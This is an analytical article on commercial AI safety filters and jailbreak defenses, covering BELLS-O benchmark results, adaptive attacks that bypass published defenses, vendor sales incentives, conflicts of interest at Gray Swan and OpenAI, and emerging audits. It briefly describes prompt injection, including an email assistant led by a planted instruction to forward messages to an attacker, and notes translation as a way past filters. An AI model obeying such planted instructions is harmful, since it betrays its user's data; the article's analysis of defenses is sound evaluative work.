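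A filter is normally one layer of several. BELLS-O tests each filter alone, so it counts a missed attack as a failure even if every current model would have refused the request. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and the model refuses 90% of those, only 1% succeed. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, which they often don't. Llama Guard, for example, did little to stop TAP's attacks on GPT-4.

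### When the attacker adapts

BELLS and BELLS-O are static tests. BELLS-O also leaves out multi-turn conversations, attacks on agents, and automated searches that keep trying prompts until one works. It excludes the searches because they produce prompts suited to one target model, and BELLS-O is meant to evaluate filters without a model behind them. But a real attacker can run such a search against the filter itself.

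*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass all 12 of the published defenses it examined. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Their result doesn't prove that any particular commercial filter would fail, but vendors draw on the same research that produced the published defenses, and a high score on old attacks gives little reason to expect a commercial filter to do better. Cygnet, for instance, scored nearly perfectly against automated attacks, but human testers still got past it.

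When attackers adapt to a filter, its measured detection rate becomes a less reliable guide than its false-positive rate. A 98% detection rate describes attackers who don't react to the filter, so it is close to a best case. The false-positive rate depends on harmless users, who mostly aren't trying to get past the filter, so it should hold up much better if the test used realistic requests. Lakera Guard's detection rates in BELLS-O therefore probably overstate how well it would stop determined attackers, but the static test is not a reason to dismiss its false alarms on plain requests.

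Static tests are still useful because they are cheap to repeat and let a buyer compare many filters on identical prompts. But they lose value once developers can train on them. CeSIA kept most of the 2025 prompts private for this reason, which meant that outsiders couldn't fully check its results. For BELLS-O, it instead released the prompts to researchers who apply for access.

CeSIA also published its testing software. *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)* describes a free framework with about 30 filters already connected, including Lakera Guard and those that Amazon and Microsoft offer their cloud customers. Gray Swan's Cygnal and Cisco AI Defense aren't included, but anyone with access to them could write the short adapter the framework needs. Gray Swan's claim to lead the market could then at least be compared with the published results. The licence covers only noncommercial use, so a company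 that wanted to test filters before buying one would probably have to ask CeSIA for permission.

A newer kind of test measures the effort an attack requires. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a ranking of four leading models that the research organisation FAR.AI launched in July 2026. The ranking estimates an attacker's cost to jailbreak each model reliably into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Unlike a detection rate on a fixed list of attacks, this cost can reflect the number of attempts and the skill involved. The ranking covers the models' own safeguards, not separate filters like Lakera Guard or Cygnal. To measure what such a filter adds, a tester could have the same attackers target the same application with the filter on and off, then compare the cost of a reliable attack.

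## How sales incentives shape robustness claims

Few deployers can measure how much effort an attack takes with a filter on and off, so most rely on what the vendor tells them. A deployer that could measure this would have little use for the vendor's advertised detection rate.

### Why buyers can't see what they are paying for

A filter's owner knows its price and hears from users about delays and false alarms, but a missed attack may leave no visible sign. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff gives the example of an email assistant that follows a planted instruction and forwards messages to an attacker as well as to the colleague the user named, so nothing seems wrong.

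The seller also picks the test, so it can choose the attacks, the harmless text and the filter's settings, and publish only its best result. A customer that later discovers an attack may blame the model for following the planted instruction, or the developer who gave the agent access to the leaked data, rather than the filter. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. Fredrikson told Latent Space that companies don't always publicise such attacks, and that Gray Swan knew of some that had done real damage. Buyers therefore seldom hear about earlier customers' problems, and a vendor that advertises 98% on an easy test can win a contract over one that reports 80% on a hard test.

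That last step is an inference, since there is little public evidence about how companies choose a filter. By the same reasoning, a vendor should work harder after the sale to reduce false alarms, which customers notice, than to reduce missed attacks. Lakera Guard raised many false alarms in CeSIA's tests, which doesn't fit that prediction unless most customers loosen the default settings.

### A market for lemons

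The economist George Akerlof described this kind of market in 1970, in *The Market for "Lemons"*. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

The table applies this to two filters, with invented figures. The strong filter costs more because its maker pays skilled people to attack it.

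| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to the vendor, per customer | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Yearly value to the customer | $100,000 | $30,000 |

If customers could tell the filters apart, both vendors could sell at a profit. Suppose customers can't, and believe that half of all filters are strong. They will pay at most the average value, ½ × $100,000 + ½ × $30,000 = $65,000. The strong vendor would lose $15,000 on each contract, so it either leaves the market or dismisses its attackers and becomes a weak vendor. Once customers realise that only weak filters remain, they will pay at most $30,000. The strong vendor can survive only if customers believe that at least five in seven filters are strong, because the average value then covers its cost of $80,000 per contract.

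Advertising doesn't solve this if both vendors can advertise the same thing. Suppose either vendor can spend $5,000 on a test on which its filter scores 98%. Both will do so, and the identical scores won't help a careful customer choose between them. A customer who believes the score will pay either vendor $100,000, which leaves the strong vendor with a profit of $15,000 and the weak one with $75,000. Trusting customers therefore reward weak filters even more than suspicious customers do. A score is informative only if a weak filter can't achieve it, which might be true of scores on an adaptive test run by outsiders.

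The market for AI filters hasn't collapsed the way Akerlof described. Cisco and Check Point entered it by acquiring companies, and Gray Swan has attracted investors. One possible reason is that many buyers still believe the advertised figures. Akerlof's model also assumes that the seller knows the quality of its product. The maker of a filter may not know how well it resists attacks that nobody has tried yet, so it can sincerely make a false claim about robustness.

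### How the pressure works in practice

Vendors publish performance claims without the tests behind them, as Check Point did with Lakera's 98% detection rate. In Gray Swan's funding announcement, Link wrote that Cygnal performs with "better latency and accuracy than other solutions", but named no test or competitor. The claim that either company deliberately chose a flattering test is only an inference. Lakera's b3 benchmark is evidence against the most cynical view, because it measures models without a filter and so can't make Lakera Guard look good. It could still help Lakera's sales by showing that models need protection.

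Robust Intelligence, Lakera and Gray Swan have all sold both attack testing and a filter. A vendor that sells both earns more when its test finds something alarming, and it may also overstate how well its filter works. Gray Swan trains its testing tool, Shade, and its filter, Cygnal, on attacks from the same contests. If a customer tests its agent with Shade before and after installing Cygnal, the improvement may partly reflect the shared training data. Attackers who use different methods might get through more often. No public test has measured the size of this effect.

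Kolter defends the combination on technical grounds. He told Latent Space that Cygnal works well because Gray Swan's attack testing provides its training material. He also described how companies that insure AI systems could use Shade to assess applicants, and how applicants that proved too risky could install safety systems such as Cygnal to become insurable. He called this hypothetical and said Gray Swan shouldn't be the only provider. If it were, it would be deciding who needs its own product.

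A vendor can also use its contract to stop customers from publishing test results. Software makers have done this since the 1980s, when Oracle reacted to an unflattering comparison by the computer scientist David DeWitt. These terms are still called DeWitt clauses. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from using wording that forbade customers to publish reviews or test results without the company's consent.

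There is less evidence about whether robustness companies use contract terms to restrict independent testing. The researchers at Scale AI who broke Cygnet thanked Gray Swan for permission to attack it, which suggests that they thought they needed it or at least wanted to be polite. Any restriction in Lakera's terms didn't stop CeSIA from publishing poor results for Lakera Guard. Nothing in CeSIA's work suggests that a contract kept Cygnal or Cisco AI Defense out of its benchmark. This evidence is too weak to blame the shortage of independent tests on such terms. A company that plans to publish a comparison should still read the current terms first, because a vendor can change them at any time.

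Gray Swan makes heavy use of its customers' names. In the headline of its funding announcement, it describes itself as "Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab", though the announcement names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users. Jake Flomenberg, a partner at one of the lead investors, said in the announcement that corporate security teams were now applying the labs' standard to their own AI systems.

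The labs do trust Gray Swan, but as Kolter has explained, they buy its testing, not its defenses. A bank that buys Cygnal because OpenAI hires Gray Swan's attackers is relying on an endorsement that OpenAI may never have given. Akerlof thought brand names could help a market like this because a brand's owner suffers when a product disappoints, but OpenAI would suffer very little if Cygnal failed at a bank.

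### Zico Kolter's two roles

Kolter co-founded Gray Swan and is its chief scientist. He has also been a director of OpenAI's nonprofit since August 2024, and chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Gray Swan tests OpenAI's models, so the committee may have to judge a model partly on results from its chair's company.

Kolter's roles at both companies could distort decisions in several ways. He could favour Gray Swan when OpenAI hires testers. Gray Swan could soften its findings, since a harsh report might embarrass both a customer and the committee that its founder leads. Gray Swan also tests models for OpenAI's competitors, who have to trust that what it learns won't reach an OpenAI director. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, and Anthropic and Meta evidently accept the last risk. But Gray Swan advertises its appearances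 in the labs' system cards, so customers who buy on that basis have reason to ask how independent the tests were.

OpenAI disclosed the connection when it announced the appointment, describing Kolter as "Chief Technical Advisor at Gray Swan", a more modest title than the ones he holds now. Kolter told The Bradford Era (2024) at the time, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing."

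The rules on what he must do about the conflict are harder to find, because OpenAI's nonprofit doesn't publish its written conflict-of-interest policy. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that directors must disclose potential conflicts and complete a disclosure form every year, and that the board's Audit Committee oversees the process.

In the same return, the nonprofit said it had not done business with any director or any company that directors control. That answer covers only the nonprofit. OpenAI's for-profit side, which develops the models, is more likely to hire testers. The nonprofit counted eight of its nine voting directors as independent. The ninth is presumably Sam Altman, the chief executive, which would mean it counted Kolter as independent under the tax form's definition. The foundation has filed a newer return, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI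 Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026), and its answers may have changed.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) that names Kolter as chair of the safety committee and bars the chair from the board of the for-profit company. Delaware set a matching condition, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These terms separate the chair from OpenAI's commercial interests but don't address the chair's own business elsewhere. The California agreement requires most directors of the for-profit to have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but this doesn't apply to Kolter because he can't sit on that board. The agreement also calls for "robust" conflict-of-interest policies throughout OpenAI but doesn't specify what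 they must contain.

OpenAI has published a recusal for another member of the committee. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined in September 2026 while advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This protects the government's work, so it isn't an exact parallel, but it shows that OpenAI can publish such a rule in one sentence. No similar statement about Kolter and Gray Swan appears to exist. Kolter may well recuse himself in private, but outsiders can't verify that. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

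Gray Swan has applied a stricter standard to Dan Hendrycks, who held a stake in the company. In July 2024 California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required audits of some AI developers. Hendrycks was associated with the bill, and Fortune (2024) reported that critics said he could profit from the audits. Gray Swan (2024) replied that it wasn't an auditing company and never would be. To avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", it still announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Kolter joined OpenAI's board about two weeks later.

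Kolter wouldn't necessarily have to sell his stake. OpenAI could announce that he takes no part in choosing or paying its outside testers, and that another member of the committee leads the discussion of Gray Swan's results.

### Schulhoff's charge and the industry's answers

Schulhoff accuses the whole industry of misleading its customers. The post, written no later than January 2026, describes a worried head of security who calls an AI security company. The company attacks the customer's models, produces a frightening list of failures and then offers a guardrail that it says will stop almost every attack. Schulhoff calls this story "somewhat speculative" and cites no particular sale.

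Schulhoff also has a commercial interest. Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, a contest platform that competes with Gray Swan's Arena, and its team sells private red teaming and courses. In the post, Schulhoff advises readers to hire or train an expert and then refers them to one of those courses. But some of the advice goes against this interest. Schulhoff tells companies other than frontier labs not to pay for attacks on a model alone, and says that most of their AI applications face no serious danger from prompt injection.

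The first part of the argument is that automated attacks always succeed because every current language model is vulnerable. Customers therefore learn nothing from the mere fact that an attack worked, but they can learn from the number of attempts it took. Shade's success rate varied widely between Claude models, which would matter to a deployer choosing between them.

Schulhoff then argues that guardrails don't work. The number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 is about 1 followed by a million zeros, so a filter that stops 99% of them still leaves more than anyone could test. The argument is weak because it doesn't show how hard the remaining attacks are to find, and nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish. *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study of adaptive attacks that Schulhoff co-wrote, is better evidence. Schulhoff adds that guardrails didn't discourage people in live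 contests, but people who enter a hacking contest are probably more persistent than most attackers.

The post also includes complaints from people in the industry about misleading evaluations and about products that work mainly in English, even though translating an attack is a well-known way to get past defenses. The post contains at least one error. Schulhoff added a note in February 2026 saying that the post misdescribes CaMeL, a defense that limits an agent's permissions to what the user's request requires.

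Schulhoff and Gray Swan agree on more than the post's title suggests. Schulhoff accepts that a narrow guardrail may be useful, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors. Kolter told Latent Space that enforcing rules specific to one business is one of the clearest reasons to use Cygnal. They disagree about whether a filter is worth having against a determined attacker. Kolter thinks perfect security is as unrealistic as software without bugs, but that a small, cheap filter can still give a company a better balance between safety and usefulness.

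Gray Swan's founders were also frank about the limits of their product, Cygnal. They said it worked well for ordinary coding agents but couldn't yet cover everything that OpenClaw, an agent with broad control of its user's computer, might do. Customers would also need conventional measures such as isolation and access controls, which are much of what Schulhoff recommends.

The company's marketing is less restrained. Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil*, published in August 2026, is a guide to spotting bad vendors. It doesn't mention Schulhoff and isn't a direct reply. Some of its advice is good, such as being wary of vendors that talk about industry checklists before asking what the customer's agent can do, or that rely on generic attacks. Gray Swan also mocks sellers who frighten customers and then produce an "antidote", but near the end of the guide it recommends its own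 contests, filter and attack software under the label "Antidote".

Two of the seven signs are awkward for Gray Swan. It warns against vendors who claim that a safe model solves the problem, although it once made a similar pitch for Cygnet. It also warns against testing a model with attacks the model generated itself, because the attacker and the target will share blind spots. Shade and Cygnal are separate models, but their shared training data raises a similar concern. Nor does Gray Swan's list advise buyers to ask for a false-positive rate or an independent test, which they would need to check its claim that Cygnal leads the market.

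### What keeps vendors honest

The frontier labs are the buyers best able to catch a false claim, because they run their own attacks and can compare the results with Gray Swan's. This should keep Gray Swan honest about its testing, but it does little to protect Cygnal's customers, since the labs have no particular reason to check a filter they aren't buying. An ordinary deployer can see a filter's false alarms during a trial but would need skilled attackers to find out which attacks it misses.

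Public contests expose failures that a vendor might prefer to hide, and Gray Swan brings in government experts as independent judges for some contests. But these public contests mostly test the labs' models. Fredrikson said businesses are reluctant to put their own agents in front of the public, so Gray Swan offers them private contests with perhaps 20 chosen attackers. A private contest helps the business that pays for it, but other buyers never see the results. Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published a contest in which the target was an application that Cygnal protected.

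The founders also have academic reputations to lose, which seems to affect what they write as researchers. Robust Intelligence published a test that weakened the case for its own filters, and the circuit breakers paper states a limit that Gray Swan's website leaves out. Concern for reputation appears to restrain claims in papers more than claims on sales pages, because other researchers will attack papers but mostly ignore sales pages.

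### Overclaiming with nothing to sell

Academic researchers with nothing to sell have made the same mistakes, so selling can't be the basic cause. Schulhoff's post contrasts the robustness that inventors reported for the defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* with how often the new attacks succeeded.

Researchers and vendors both benefit when a defense seems to work, because that makes it easier to publish or sell. In both cases, the inventor usually chooses the attacks used to test the defense, and may not think of one that would break it. These causes of overstated robustness would remain even if vendors gave their filters away.

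Sales incentives probably help false claims survive longer. Researchers usually describe their defenses in enough detail for others to break them, which is how a single paper could overturn 12 sets of results. Vendors' exaggerations are harder to correct because a vendor can keep its model and its test private, update the product without notice and leave the old figure on its website. Nobody has had the same adaptive attackers test a group of commercial filters and a group of academic ones, so there is no good evidence yet that vendors exaggerate more than academics.

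### Whether the new audits would help

Akerlof also mentioned licensing as a way to reassure buyers, and audits could serve a similar purpose. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, a deadline that implements a voluntary accord with the White House. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

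Selling filters doesn't appear to bring a company under either measure. Cisco, Check Point, Beacon and Gray Swan aren't among the six companies in the Reuters report, and the Illinois requirement applies to developers of frontier models. An auditor could therefore approve everything OpenAI does without looking at the detection rate Check Point advertises for Lakera.

The audits might still cover the labs' own claims about robustness. If a lab's safety plan depends on outside jailbreak tests, an auditor could ask how many attempts the testers had, which safeguards were on, and whether the testers had other ties to the lab. At OpenAI, the answer to that last question would involve Kolter. But an auditor might only confirm that the tests took place. It is too early to know how thorough the audits will be, because the White House's minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January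 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The labs will also hire their own auditors, so an auditor will have some of the same reasons to please its customer as a filter vendor has.

Ordinary advertising law is a more direct way to challenge a vendor's figures. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and its order requires Workado to have evidence for any such future claim. A regulator could also ask sellers of AI filters for their evidence, though no regulator appears to have done so yet.
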